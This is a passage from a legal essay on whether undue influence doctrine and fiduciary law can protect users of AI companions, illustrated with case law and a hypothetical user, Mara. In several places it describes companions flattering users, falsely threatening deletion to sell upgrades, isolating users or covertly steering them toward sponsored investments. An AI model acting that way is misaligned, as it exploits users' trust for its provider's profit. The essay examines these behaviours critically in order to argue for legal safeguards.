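Disclosure doesn't fully solve this problem. Lange compares the problem to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him from beneath her balcony. Even if Roxane knew this, she could not hold Christian to promises that weren't his, and Cyrano would still be outside the relationship. Lange makes an exception for a companion that the user controls and runs on her own equipment, because no outsider can revise it. Such a companion could still influence her unduly, so escaping the provider's power protects only part of her autonomy.

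### Human partners under outside pressure

Human partners also change because of outsiders. An employer may post a husband abroad, a psychiatrist may prescribe a drug that leaves him flat and distant, or his parents may turn him against his wife. Lange replies that such influence is only partial and that the person can resist it. A manager can set a barista's hours but not her personality, and parents who dislike a nanny's temperament have to hire someone else. The husband on the new drug can notice how it is affecting his marriage and ask for a different prescription.

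A harder case is a man who joins a sect whose leader tells him how to speak to his wife and may order him to leave her. If he always obeys, his wife's position is close to that of a Replika user after the update. Most people would say that she has lost her husband to the leader, which supports Lange's view of what relationships need. But the case also suggests that human and AI partners differ here in degree, not in kind as Lange believes. The difference is still large, because the husband might defy the leader if his wife pleads with him, while a companion cannot refuse an update.

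Providers also have this power over all their users at once. Luka changed a great many relationships with a single decision, though it was not a partner in any of them. By contrast, a jealous mother-in-law can spoil one marriage and has to live with the family afterwards.

A provider's power to alter a companion can also protect users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse harmful ideas, then withdrew it within days. When GPT-5 replaced an older model that August, many people with AI partners felt that the company had silenced or "lobotomized" them, but one respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey was pleased to have a companion that was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". If providers could never alter a companion, users would be stuck with its faults. It would be better to keep the power and put checks on it.

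Some users try to escape the provider's control by moving their companion's instructions and saved memories to another company's model. This gives them some bargaining power, but the new company can change the companion too.

For Mara, the provider's power matters even if the provider has behaved perfectly so far. She trusts the companion's name, manner and shared memories, which would all stay the same if its goals changed. It might help her think clearly for fourteen months and then, after an update, begin to favour whichever fund paid the provider a commission. Her experience would still give her good reason to believe it.

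## Undue influence in law

If Mara believed that her companion had misused her trust, she could ask a court to undo what she had agreed to. In England and countries that inherited its law, such as Australia, her best ground would probably be undue influence. This doctrine allows a court to cancel a gift or contract that someone obtained by misusing influence over the person who made it. Judges developed it in cases about parents, priests, lawyers and lovers, so it is unclear how it applies to software, or who would have to give Mara's money back.

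### How the intention came about

The English common law at first offered relief only from duress, which meant little more than physical violence. Equity, a separate body of rules that judges developed to correct the common law's harsher results, went further. In 1807 Lord Eldon wrote that the question was "how the intention was produced". A court can cancel a document that a woman fully understood and wanted to sign if someone used unacceptable means to make her want to sign it.

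The leading modern judgment is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, described two forms of undue influence. One is improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other arises when one person has gained influence over another through their relationship and takes unfair advantage of it. The person with influence may not need to apply pressure, because the other already tends to agree to whatever they suggest.

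Lawyers often call these "actual" and "presumed" undue influence, because people usually prove the second kind using a presumption. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father in debt got his children to secure his mortgages with property they were due to receive. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the father had to give an explanation because the children were still under his control and none seemed to know anything about business. He never came to court, and the children won.

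### Trust and a transaction that calls for explanation

The classic case is *Allcard v Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. A woman joined a sisterhood that required poverty and obedience, and gave it almost everything she owned. Its rules also forbade sisters to ask outsiders for advice without the Mother Superior's permission. About six years after leaving, she sued for the return of her property. The court found that she had been under undue influence, but she lost because she had waited too long to sue.

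Lord Justice Lindley explained that the law protects people from "being victimised by other people", not from their own folly. He thought that influence alone was not enough to cast doubt on a gift, but if a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient had to justify it.

The House of Lords set two conditions for inferring undue influence. The person complaining must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. She must also show that the transaction calls for explanation, because their relationship does not readily account for it. If she proves both, the court will infer that he misused his influence unless he produces evidence that she decided freely. The worse the transaction was for her, the more convincing his explanation has to be.

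In a few relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law presumes influence whatever the evidence. Husband and wife are not included, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large benefit out of affection.

Lord Nicholls pointed out that without the second condition, the law would treat every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect. The earlier formula for how much an agreement shows about what someone wanted supports his point. Suppose that a persuader wins over a fifth of the people who would otherwise refuse. If 80% of people would have made a gift anyway, there is a 95% chance that someone who made it is one of them. If only 5% would have, the chance is 21%. An unusual gift is therefore much more likely than a common one to result from persuasion. The persuasion may still have been honest, so the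 law lets the stronger party explain.

Lord Nicholls also thought it natural for a husband to exaggerate somewhat about his business's prospects when he asks his wife to support it, and he did not want courts to treat this as misconduct. He took a different view of a husband who gives her an inaccurate account of the transaction, or who puts his own interests first when she trusts him to decide for them both. His standard was what one would expect of a reasonable husband, and there is no comparable standard for an AI companion.

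### Independent advice and the banks

The stronger party can often rebut the presumption by showing that the weaker party had independent advice. A solicitor can make sure that she understands what she is giving away and can tell her she is free to refuse. But someone may fully understand a gift and still be unable to refuse the person who wants it. The House of Lords therefore treated advice as one piece of evidence, whose weight depends on whether it freed her from the influence.

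Advice has a different role when the transaction is with a third party. A bank that lends to a husband usually doesn't know what he said to his wife at home. In an earlier case, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, the Lords had decided that the bank could still lose its security if it ignored the risk that he had pressured or misled her. Under *Etridge*, the bank must take precautions whenever one partner in a couple offers to guarantee the other's debts. Usually it has a solicitor confirm that they have explained the risks to the guarantor.

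The wives' lawyers argued that such advice was often a charade. The Lords still refused to make solicitors certify that a wife was free from undue influence, because the questions would outrage many wives, solicitors could seldom discover the truth, and the inquiry would be expensive. The precautions therefore ensure only that a wife knows what she is risking, and she may still not be free to refuse.

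Catherine Waller-Edwards's case tested how far this duty extends. She was emotionally vulnerable in 2011 when she began a relationship with a Mr Bishop, but she owned her home outright and had substantial savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building, and in 2013 the couple remortgaged it for £384,000. As far as the bank knew, most of the loan was for their joint benefit, but £39,500 would pay off his car loan and credit card. After the relationship ended, they fell behind on the payments, and the bank tried to take the house.

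Three lower courts held that the bank had not needed to take precautions, because it was reasonable to see the loan as a joint one. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), all five judges disagreed. They held that a lender must take precautions if more than a trivial part of such a loan goes to pay one partner's debts, and in this case the share was about 10%. The court preferred a clear rule based on what a lender can see in the application, so that no bank has to judge a couple's relationship.

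A similar rule could work for AI companions. It might require a provider to pause any payment above a set amount and suggest that the user talk to someone independent, however attached the user seems. Hiring a solicitor would make no sense for a monthly subscription that costs less than ten minutes of the solicitor's time, but paying for an hour with a financial adviser would be reasonable for a payment of 20,000 pounds. An AI system from another company might also give useful advice, if that company earned nothing from the decision. The companion's own advice would not count as independent, however good it was.

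### The solicitor who bought a house

Being cleverer or better informed does not protect people from the influence of someone they love. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* sets out the judgments in a case about a solicitor, Louis Diprose, who met Carol Louth at a party in Tasmania in 1981. He fell completely in love with her, but she did not love him. They slept together twice in seven years. She turned down his proposal and moved to Adelaide, and he followed her there a few months later. He wrote her a volume of love poems, gave her jewellery and a washing machine, and paid some of her household bills. She told him plainly that she was happy to have him as a friend.

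Louth and her two children were living at low rent in a house that belonged to her sister's husband. After the couple broke up, the husband remarked that Louth might pay more rent or put her name on a housing list, since she couldn't count on staying for ever. She told Diprose that the house would have to be sold and that she would kill herself if she had to leave. She had shown him scars on her wrist. In 1985 Diprose bought the house for 58,000 Australian dollars and, because she insisted, put it in her name. Three years later they quarrelled. He asked her to transfer the house to him, she refused, and he sued.

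The trial judge found that Louth had dishonestly "manufactured an atmosphere of crisis". In 1992 the High Court of Australia upheld his decision by six votes to one, and she lost the house. The ground was unconscionable conduct, a doctrine closely related to undue influence. It applies when a person has a special disadvantage that seriously affects their ability to judge their own interests, and someone who knows or should know of it unfairly exploits it. Unlike undue influence, it does not require that the other party overbore the person's will. Justice Deane stressed that Diprose's infatuation was not enough by itself. Diprose won because Louth had used it, together with deceit, to get the house.

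Justice Toohey dissented, and critics have since shared his doubts about how the courts portrayed Louth. He objected to the trial judge's use of phrases such as "utter infatuation" and "bizarre behaviour". He thought Louth had never misled Diprose about her feelings. Diprose was a practising lawyer who knew what it meant to put a house in someone's name. Buying it was his idea, and he had plenty of time to think it over. Toohey also thought the evidence did not show that Louth had invented the crisis.

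He was surely right that a woman doesn't exploit a man merely by accepting presents after telling him she doesn't love him. But telling him so would not excuse lying to him about eviction, so the case depended on whether she had lied. The majority relied on the trial judge, who had watched both of them give evidence and thought her calculating. A dispute with an AI provider would depend less on such impressions, since the messages are usually on record.

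Suppose an AI companion falsely tells a user who loves it that the provider will delete it tonight unless she buys a more expensive plan. If she pays, her position is much like Diprose's, even if she is a software engineer who knows exactly how chatbots work.

### The bride who ignored her lawyer

Unlike Diprose, who had believed a false story, the bride in the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) knew the truth and had an excellent lawyer, and still won. The court gave the couple pseudonyms. Ms Thorne was 36, came from eastern Europe and had no substantial assets. Mr Kennedy was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least 18 million Australian dollars. They met through a website in 2006, and early on he told her he would marry her if he liked her, but she would have to "sign paper" because his money was for his children.

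She moved to Australia to live with him. Eleven days before the wedding, he told her that they were going to see solicitors about an agreement and that there would be no wedding unless she signed it. He drove her to an independent solicitor the next day and waited in the car. By then her dress was ready, the guests had their invitations, and he had flown her parents and sister to Australia.

If the couple separated within three years, Thorne would receive nothing. If they separated later without children, she would get one payment of 50,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation. The solicitor called this "piteously small" and told her not to sign. Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Thorne signed it four days before the wedding. In November she signed a nearly identical replacement, again against the solicitor's advice. Kennedy had phoned during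 her meeting with the solicitor to ask how much longer she would be. The couple separated in 2011.

The trial judge found that Thorne had believed she had no choice. She depended on Kennedy for everything, she hoped to have a child with him, and she was about to marry in front of her family. If the relationship ended, she would have no job, visa, home or community. An appeal court reversed the decision, partly because she had known from the start that he meant to keep his wealth for his children. The High Court unanimously set both agreements aside. Five of its seven judges found undue influence as well as unconscionable conduct.

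These five judges did not think that Thorne had lost all ability to choose. A person who compares her options and picks one can still lack free will in the legal sense if another person's will has seriously impaired her judgement. The judges also said that Kennedy's greater wealth would not have been enough on its own, but that it mattered in combination with her dependence, his refusal to negotiate anything important, and the lack of time to reflect.

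The solicitor's advice helped Thorne's case instead of protecting Kennedy, because someone who signs an agreement after her own lawyer has told her it is terrible may not be deciding freely. This reasoning is risky if taken too far, since people often freely ignore good advice. A rich woman who ignored the same warning because she was sure of her marriage would have little cause for complaint. The solicitor told Thorne what she would lose by signing, but the advice did not reduce what she would lose by refusing. She might have needed a visa, somewhere to live and a few months' money to be free to refuse.

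Mara's position is much easier, since she could leave her companion without losing her home or her right to live in the country. For a user with hardly any other company, the loss could still be serious enough to affect her judgement. Warning her about the price of renewal would not help much if she dreads being alone. Helping her find other company, or giving her a few more weeks to decide, might help more.

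The court also refused to presume influence between two people just because they are engaged. English judges had presumed it in 1848, but by 1961 one judge thought the idea out of date, given the changed position of women. In 2017 the Australian judges observed that people become engaged in very varied circumstances. Users of AI companions vary at least as much, and over a third of those in the Elon survey would not at all miss talking to AI about personal matters. A general presumption that companions have influence over their users would therefore be hard to defend. Courts might more reasonably presume it for an AI that a provider sells as a therapist, because they already presume that doctors have influence over their patients.

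### The will, the wrong or the relationship

Lawyers disagree about why the law undoes transactions made under undue influence, and the answer matters a great deal when the influence comes from software. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that the doctrine generally concerns influence between humans, while an AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined.

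Birks and Chin (1997), in *On the Nature of Undue Influence*, base the doctrine on the weaker party's excessive dependence. They would treat all cases of improper pressure as duress. In the remaining cases, a court intervenes because the relationship has markedly impaired one person's capacity for independent judgement, even if the other person did nothing wicked.

Others think undue influence requires wrongdoing by the stronger party. Sheehan (2016), in *Defendant-Sided Unjust Factors*, shows that the decisions support both views. In the English case *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), an increasingly frail man gave Osborn, who had been helping him for eighteen months, investments worth about £300,000. The gift left the donor with a large tax bill and too little to live on. The court did not require proof that Osborn was at fault. But in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Chandra* (2011), Lord Justice Patten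 said that references to abuse and exploitation in the earlier cases implied conscious wrongdoing.

Mindy Chen-Wishart considers both views too narrow and focuses on the relationship. As Sheehan describes her account, one person lets her guard down because she trusts the other to look after her interests, and he then uses the relationship to get something he should not have. A request that would be proper from a stranger could therefore be improper from a trusted friend, because the friend has invited her to stop protecting herself.

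A hypothetical case shows how these accounts differ. A user pays the provider £30,000 in a year for virtual presents for her companion. The companion has no intentions of its own, and no employee told it to ask for presents, but its training reinforced asking because it kept users interested.

On Birks and Chin's account, the companion's lack of intentions is irrelevant. The court would ask whether the user had become too dependent to judge for herself, and if so, the provider would have to return the money. The difficulty is that this might apply even to a provider that had taken every reasonable care, though the refund would not be a punishment, since the provider should never have had the money.

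If wrongdoing is essential, the user must identify a wrongdoer. She would probably succeed if the provider knew that its companions were drawing large sums from lonely people and let them continue. If nobody at the provider had noticed, her claim would fail under Patten's requirement of conscious wrongdoing, which would give providers a reason not to look. One way to close this gap is to judge conduct by what a careful party would have done. Marks reports in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI systems "risky agents without intentions" and want the law to hold them to objective standards of this kind.

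Chen-Wishart's approach would lead a court to consider what a trusted companion may properly accept. A good friend would not let a lonely woman spend £30,000 on presents for him, whatever his motives were. The approach is hard to apply here because the user trusted the companion, but the provider took the money. In Benjamin Lange's view, the provider is entirely outside the relationship.

The provider should not be able to escape in this way. Christina Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, describes developers as having extensive but hidden and incomplete influence over what an AI agent does, even when it supposedly acts for its user. A company that sells a relationship and controls one side of it can fairly be held to what that relationship requires. If courts accept this, Chen-Wishart's account suits AI companions best, because it doesn't require a guilty mind but still distinguishes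 a provider that abuses trust from one that has devoted customers.

Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, would extend the doctrine much further, to every kind of manipulation in contracts, including digital tricks that exploit weaknesses all humans share. Many of these tricks deserve a remedy, but the presumption works because it singles out unusual relationships and transactions, which it can't do if everyone counts as vulnerable to every website. Consumer protection law is probably a better answer to tricks that work on strangers.

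### Mara's three choices in court

If English law applied to Mara, her main argument would be undue influence. She could not rely much on unconscionable conduct because, as Sheehan notes, English courts seldom use that doctrine and confine it to morally reprehensible behaviour.

Because the renewal is a contract with the provider, Mara could sue the provider to undo it. She could probably show that she trusted the companion, given the record of more than 400 evenings. The second condition is harder to meet, because even a costly subscription has an ordinary explanation if she enjoys talking to the companion every night. A court would be more suspicious if the price were a third of her salary, or if she had paid for twenty years in advance.

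Without the presumption, she would have to prove that the companion had misused its influence. Evidence that it had made a false threat of deletion or reproached her for months might be enough, but a single "I'll miss you" would hardly be. If she won, the court could cancel the renewal and order a refund, perhaps with a deduction for the months she had used.

Refusing the job may have changed her life more than any of her other choices, but undue influence doctrine protects that choice least. She made no gift or contract that a court could undo, and the employer did nothing wrong. Even if the companion had lied to her about the other city every night for a month, the doctrine could not get her the job.

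Moving 20,000 pounds into a fund would be unremarkable if Mara had ten times as much in savings, but it would call for explanation if it was all she had and the fund was risky. Even if she proved undue influence, she could not necessarily cancel the purchase, because her contract is with the fund, a third party like the banks in the guarantee cases. Traditionally, an outsider who gave something in return keeps the benefit of the contract unless it knew of the misconduct. The stricter rule for banks concerns guarantees, where one person takes on another's debt for nothing in return, and an ordinary investment does not resemble a guarantee.

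Her claim would be much stronger if the fund had paid the provider to have companions recommend it and knew how they did so. She could then try to return her holding and recover the 20,000 pounds from the fund. If the fund had paid nothing and knew nothing, she would have to claim against the provider instead. Whether the provider owed her loyalty as an adviser is a question about fiduciary duties.

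In principle, it would not matter if the fund had done well, though few people go to court to undo a profitable investment. The Lords confirmed that a transaction can be the result of undue influence even if it did not harm the weaker party.

Shifting the burden of proof would help Mara more than it helps most people. A wife in court can at least guess at her husband's reasons, but the provider holds most of the evidence about why the companion wrote what it did. If Mara could establish the two conditions, the provider would have to reveal enough of that evidence to show that she had decided freely, or risk losing.

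### Transactions and relationships

Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can return a house or cancel a debt, but it cannot end a relationship or make one healthier. Mara could get back every pound and still talk to the same companion that night. The doctrine also does not cover influence that leads to no transaction. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* considers a companion that gradually moves its user towards more intolerant political views, and finds significant gaps in the law. Undue influence does not apply to that case, because the user has signed nothing and given nothing away.

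Courts also tend to apply the doctrine late. The sister in *Allcard* had left her convent, Diprose had quarrelled with Louth, and Thorne and Waller-Edwards had both separated from their partners before their disputes reached court. In another Australian case, *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), an illiterate man of 67 gave away his only land without understanding that he could not get it back, and the gift was challenged only after his death. Someone who is still devoted to her companion is unlikely to sue its provider, and relatives can't normally sue for her while she is capable of deciding for herself. If she leaves and then waits for years, as the sister in *Allcard* did, she may lose her claim.

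## What the stronger party owes

A court can undo a bargain after someone has misused influence, but fiduciary law sets limits on the stronger party from the start. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer, doctor or guardian, holds power over another person's interests and must use it loyally for that person. The law lets fiduciaries keep their advantage over the people who depend on them, since clients need a lawyer who knows more law than they do, but it restricts how fiduciaries may use that advantage.

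This approach looks promising for AI companions because Mara will probably never know as much as her companion, and she may be glad that it knows so much. But judges developed these duties mainly for people who manage money, give advice or treat patients, not for romantic partners.

### Loyalty, care and confidentiality

A fiduciary's central duty is loyalty, which Leib calls a duty of unselfishness in *Friends as Fiduciaries*. A fiduciary may not profit from her position without the other person's informed consent, even if her profit does that person no harm. She also owes care, which means reasonable diligence, and confidentiality, which forbids her to pass on what she has learned or use it for herself.

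At least in company law, the duty of care is weaker in practice than the duty of loyalty. Someone who alleges carelessness has to prove that it harmed him, and courts excuse many honest mistakes. A disloyal fiduciary usually has to give up her whole profit, even if no one was harmed. One reason is that people rely on fiduciaries so broadly that they can seldom say exactly what they expected, so a court can measure the fiduciary's gain more easily than their loss.

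Fiduciaries also have less freedom to flatter. In the 1960s a Florida dance school praised the talent of Audrey Vokes, a widow of 51 with no family, until she had bought 2,302 hours of lessons for about $31,000. By her account she had no aptitude and could hardly hear the beat. A buyer normally can't sue over false praise, because it is opinion, not fact. But in a 1968 passage that Leib quotes, the appeal court said this rule does not apply between a fiduciary and the person who trusts him. It let Vokes sue, largely because the school knew far better than she did whether she could dance.

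Some relationships, such as lawyer and client, are always fiduciary. Courts can also find that other relationships are fiduciary on their facts, if one person trusts another who dominates her or to whom she is especially vulnerable. The relationship between an AI companion's provider and its user is not traditionally in the first group, so Mara would have to persuade a court that hers is fiduciary on its facts.

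### From personal data to AI companions

Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed that online companies should owe their users fiduciary duties. A company that holds someone's secrets is like a trustee who looks after their property, since the secrets may be just as valuable. His motive was partly constitutional. The First Amendment may protect a stranger who reveals an embarrassing fact about you, but it generally does not protect your lawyer for doing the same. A legislature that treated companies as fiduciaries could therefore restrict what they did with personal data without violating their freedom of speech.

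Balkin wanted the duties to vary with the kind of trust and dependence a service encourages, not with the company's size. On this view, a small AI companion firm with a few thousand devoted users could owe them more than a large search company owes its users.

The best-known objections came from two other law professors, Khan and Pozen (2019). In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they feared that the idea would make people complacent about the power of large platforms. *Symposium*, a summary of their argument, concentrates on Facebook. The company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Its paying customers are advertisers. It could connect people without most of the data it collects, whereas a doctor needs to know her patient's symptoms. Surveys also suggested that over two thirds of users did not know that Facebook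 collected data to classify their interests, so they could hardly have agreed to the terms of the relationship.

The argument about shareholders is weaker than it seems, because directors have to make money within the law, and a duty to users would be one more law. Private hospitals have shareholders too, but that doesn't allow their doctors to put profits before patients. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) defends the proposal and reports that it had support from both main American parties.

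The point about business models is more serious. If users pay a subscription, the provider's interests overlap a good deal with theirs, except when a user would be better off leaving. Private therapists have the same conflict because they lose income when a patient recovers, so we forbid them to prolong treatment for the fee. But if advertisers pay to influence what a companion says, the provider is selling influence that loyalty would oblige it to protect.

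Marks thinks the original proposal failed because platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and vulnerability arising from users' trust. He argues that AI systems have all three because companies market them as advisers, therapists, agents and companions.

Companions fit this description only partly. They invite trust, but a romance has no defined purpose as a tax return does, and Mara has not given her companion control of anything. She listens to it and then acts herself. The case for treating her provider as a fiduciary is therefore stronger for the evening when she asked about the fund than for the many evenings of casual conversation.

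Marks allows for such differences. He would have courts examine how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. The duties would cover only what the system took on. A company that advertises a partner who will always put you first invites far more reliance than one that offers a writing tool a user happens to fall in love with. He also thinks companies should not be able to escape these duties through their terms of service, and that courts could apply them now without new legislation.

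Velasco, another legal scholar, is wary of such extensions in general. He points out that fiduciary law is very demanding and often doesn't quite work in new areas.

### Whether loyalty fits love

Leib thinks close friends should sometimes count as fiduciaries. In his invented example, John and David have talked for years about starting an environmentally friendly drinks company in China. While John is away doing research, David takes the idea to a wealthy acquaintance and gets a million-dollar contract. The friends had signed nothing, but most of us would say David had betrayed John. Leib would let John sue for a share that reflects what he contributed to the idea.

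*Huck and Jim and Law*, Posner's review of Leib's later book on the subject, describes the common reaction that anyone who wants the law to regulate friendship doesn't understand friendship. Leib answers that American courts already regulate friendship.

Friends and lovers also have interests of their own, which a trustee is supposed to set aside. A husband may ask his wife to give up a holiday because he wants a new kitchen, and she would find it odd if he never wanted anything. An AI lover that always put its user first would be the servile partner that Klonschinski and Kühler object to. Leib deals with this by weakening the duty, so that friends need not be altruists and a court would step in only for bad faith, such as secretly profiting from something a friend said in confidence.

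The answer is simpler with an AI companion, because the character can be the lover while the provider is the fiduciary. The character can sulk about a film, stick to its own opinion or take days to forgive an insult without making the provider disloyal. The provider is disloyal if it makes the character sulk to sell something.

Courtship is harder to reconcile with professional loyalty. Therapists may not sleep with their patients, so a provider that owed its users everything a therapist owes could not sell them romance. Marks avoids this by denying that the provider becomes the user's doctor or lawyer. The provider's duties come from what it undertook to do, and a company that openly sells romance has undertaken to provide it. The stricter professional rules suit companions that offer treatment, and TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* likewise says the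 case for such duties is strongest in healthcare and therapy.

A general assistant, however, may be Mara's lover at nine o'clock and her financial adviser at ten. Human couples manage this too. An accountant may do his wife's taxes, but he shouldn't take a secret commission on what he tells her to buy. Combining the roles seems acceptable as long as nobody uses the affection to get her to follow the advice.

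A legal duty might also damage the relationship it is meant to protect. A woman wants her partner to be kind because he loves her, and would be dismayed to learn he was obeying a court. She may also want an equal rather than a guardian. Leib replies that when courts speak of a fiduciary's superiority, they are really concerned with the other person's vulnerability, and equals can be very vulnerable to each other. He adds that marriage carries heavy legal duties, yet spouses still trust each other. DeMott goes further and argues that fiduciary law can reinforce loyalty that people already feel.

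These replies do not make Mara and her companion equals. But the duty would stop the company behind the companion from exploiting her love, without requiring anyone to love her. She has no reason to want that company as a partner, even an equal one.

The worry about guardianship is more justified when the duty is one of care. A provider required to promote Mara's good might decide that she should go out more and lock her out of the app at ten. The duties owed to users of AI companions should therefore consist mainly of prohibitions, as duties of loyalty usually do, because a provider can refrain from exploiting Mara without deciding how she ought to live.

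Leib would not apply the presumption of undue influence to gifts between friends, because presents are a natural part of friendship. Providers of AI companions should not get this exception, because a present to an AI companion goes to a company, which will never give the user anything in return. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) cites a widely reported case in which a woman discovered that her husband had spent 10,000 dollars on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. A provider that receives such sums should have to explain how it got them.

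### Lessons from family law

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington looks for rules about AI companions in family law, where courts regularly deal with intimacy and unequal power. The American legal system once treated abuse within families as a private matter, and critics objected that staying out was also a choice, because it left the stronger person in control. Huntington argues that if lawmakers do nothing about AI companions, they likewise choose to leave power with the technology companies that provide them.

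Family law overrides adults' choices less readily than children's. A court can remove a child from abusive parents without asking what the child wants, but an abused adult generally decides for herself whether to seek a civil protection order and when to end it. Huntington suggests that light measures, such as warning labels, may be appropriate for adults, and that stricter ones, perhaps including a minimum age, would be justified for minors. For example, she accepts that an adult might choose one of the companions that imitate a possessive boyfriend, but thinks regulators could keep them from minors.

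American states disagree about whether to act against emotional abuse even between humans. By one count that Huntington cites, about a third recognise it as domestic abuse that a court can act on. Emotional abuse is hard to define, false accusations are hard to disprove because it happens in private, and some fear that the state would use such laws mainly against poor families. The last two concerns are weaker when the accused is a company that appears to keep a record of every conversation.

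Huntington's most useful distinction is between a friend and a therapist. The state leaves you both alone when you ask a friend for advice about your depression, but it closely regulates someone you pay for their claimed expertise. The conversations may be equally intimate, but the second is commercial and professional. Huntington would therefore require AI companions marketed as therapy to meet professional standards. Her distinction also suggests that the law can leave conversations with other companions mostly alone and regulate how providers make money from them, since a romance with an AI may feel as private as a friendship but is run as a business.

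Some providers of AI companions don't make money from their users. New York State's Office for the Aging, for example, gives AI companions to older people free of charge. A user who pays nothing and sees no advertisements has less to fear from a conflict of interest, though the manufacturer still wants the state to renew its order.

### Who owes the duty

Some scholars would place fiduciary duties on the AI itself. *Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024) proposes this for systems that can make decisions as humans do, such as AI board members and robotic advisers. This would not help Mara, because her companion has no money to return and cannot rewrite its own instructions, and penalizing it would leave the provider's profits untouched. Engineers can still build systems that behave loyally, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) recommends fiduciary duty as a design principle for conversational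 agents, but a person or company has to be held responsible when the design fails.

One company may train a companion's model while another builds the app and writes the character. Marks puts the duty on the deployer, the company that offers the system to users. Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) presents a similar proposal for European law, in which a duty of care arises from users' serious need and falls mainly on the operator of the application. According to Forkast, an August 2026 Stanford policy brief proposes fiduciary duties for those who build AI agents as well as those who deploy them.

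The company that runs the app should be held responsible first, because it chooses the character, sets the price and sells any advertising. The model's developer should be responsible for what only it controls, such as training that rewards clingy behavior.

A provider's duties are harder to determine when a user turns a general assistant into a partner without any encouragement. The provider promised her nothing, but after she has called the assistant her husband for a year, it would be wrong to use it to sell her things. Requiring the company to search everyone's conversations for signs of love would do more harm than the selling it was meant to prevent. It would be better to apply the same few prohibitions for all users, since secret commissions don't benefit people who only want recipes either. A person who runs an open model on her own computer has no provider to owe her these duties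 or profit from her attachment.

### What loyalty would forbid in Mara's case

Suppose the fund paid Mara's provider a commission of 3%, or 600 pounds, and nobody told her. Even if she could not cancel the purchase, she might have a fiduciary claim against the provider. If a court decided that the provider had acted as her adviser, it could make the provider hand over the 600 pounds even if her investment had doubled. If she had lost money because of disloyal advice, she could claim that loss too.

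The provider might have avoided this by telling her and getting her consent, but the disclosure has to be thorough. In a 1926 judgment that Leib quotes, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that disclosure must "lay bare the truth, without ambiguity or reservation". A small "Sponsored" label would hardly do that, and such labels made little difference to shoppers in the book experiment.

Figueroa would ban undisclosed promotion in companions' conversations and keep commercial and non-commercial exchanges clearly separate. He concedes that the harm to one user may look trivial, but argues that it becomes large across a market and corrupts the conversations themselves. If a companion might be advertising at any moment, its user can no longer take a friendly suggestion at face value. Separation would protect Mara better than disclosure alone. A provider that needs the income could show advertisements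 beside the conversation, where she would recognise them. That might bring in less money, and free companions might become rarer or worse, which would hurt poor and lonely users most. Even so, a free companion that secretly uses its user's trust to sell things is a bad deal for someone with little money to lose.

Charging Mara for the renewal is no more disloyal than billing a client, but using her confidences to get the money would be disloyal. If she has told her companion that she is terrified of abandonment, and it raises the subject when her subscription is about to run out, the provider is using her secret against her. A single "I'll miss you" at that point is a borderline case. A cautious provider would keep its characters out of renewals altogether, but let them express sadness at other times.

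Cutting someone off from her friends is a familiar sign of a disloyal adviser. Leib notes that courts routinely find undue influence when fiduciaries isolate a donor from people close to her. A companion may still tell Mara that a friend treats her badly if it has grounds to think so, but the provider may not train it to make such remarks in order to isolate users and keep them as customers longer. Similarly, the companion may honestly say that she would be unhappy if she took the job in the other city, but the provider may not train it to turn cold whenever a customer talks of moving.

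Mara could not detect such training from her own conversations. Investigators would have to test the companion on hundreds of invented users, half planning to move and half planning to stay, and compare the replies. If the investigators proved disloyalty, a court might make the provider refund her subscription.

### What the law now requires

American laws on AI companions are mostly about suicide, children and making clear that the chatbot isn't human. The most influential is California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). Most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting begins in July 2027 (Bass, Berry & Sims, *California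 Companion Chatbot Bill*).

SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. Under California Legislature's *California § 22602* (2025), the operator must also disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. Mara knows what her companion is, so her provider might not owe her even that disclosure. Users the operator knows are minors get more protection, including reminders every three hours to take a break and a ban on sexually explicit material. California Legislature's *CA SB300* (2026), a bill to amend the same section, was before an Assembly committee in July 2026.

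New York passed its law earlier in 2025, as part of the state budget. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The law applies to adults but does not address advertising or emotional pressure.

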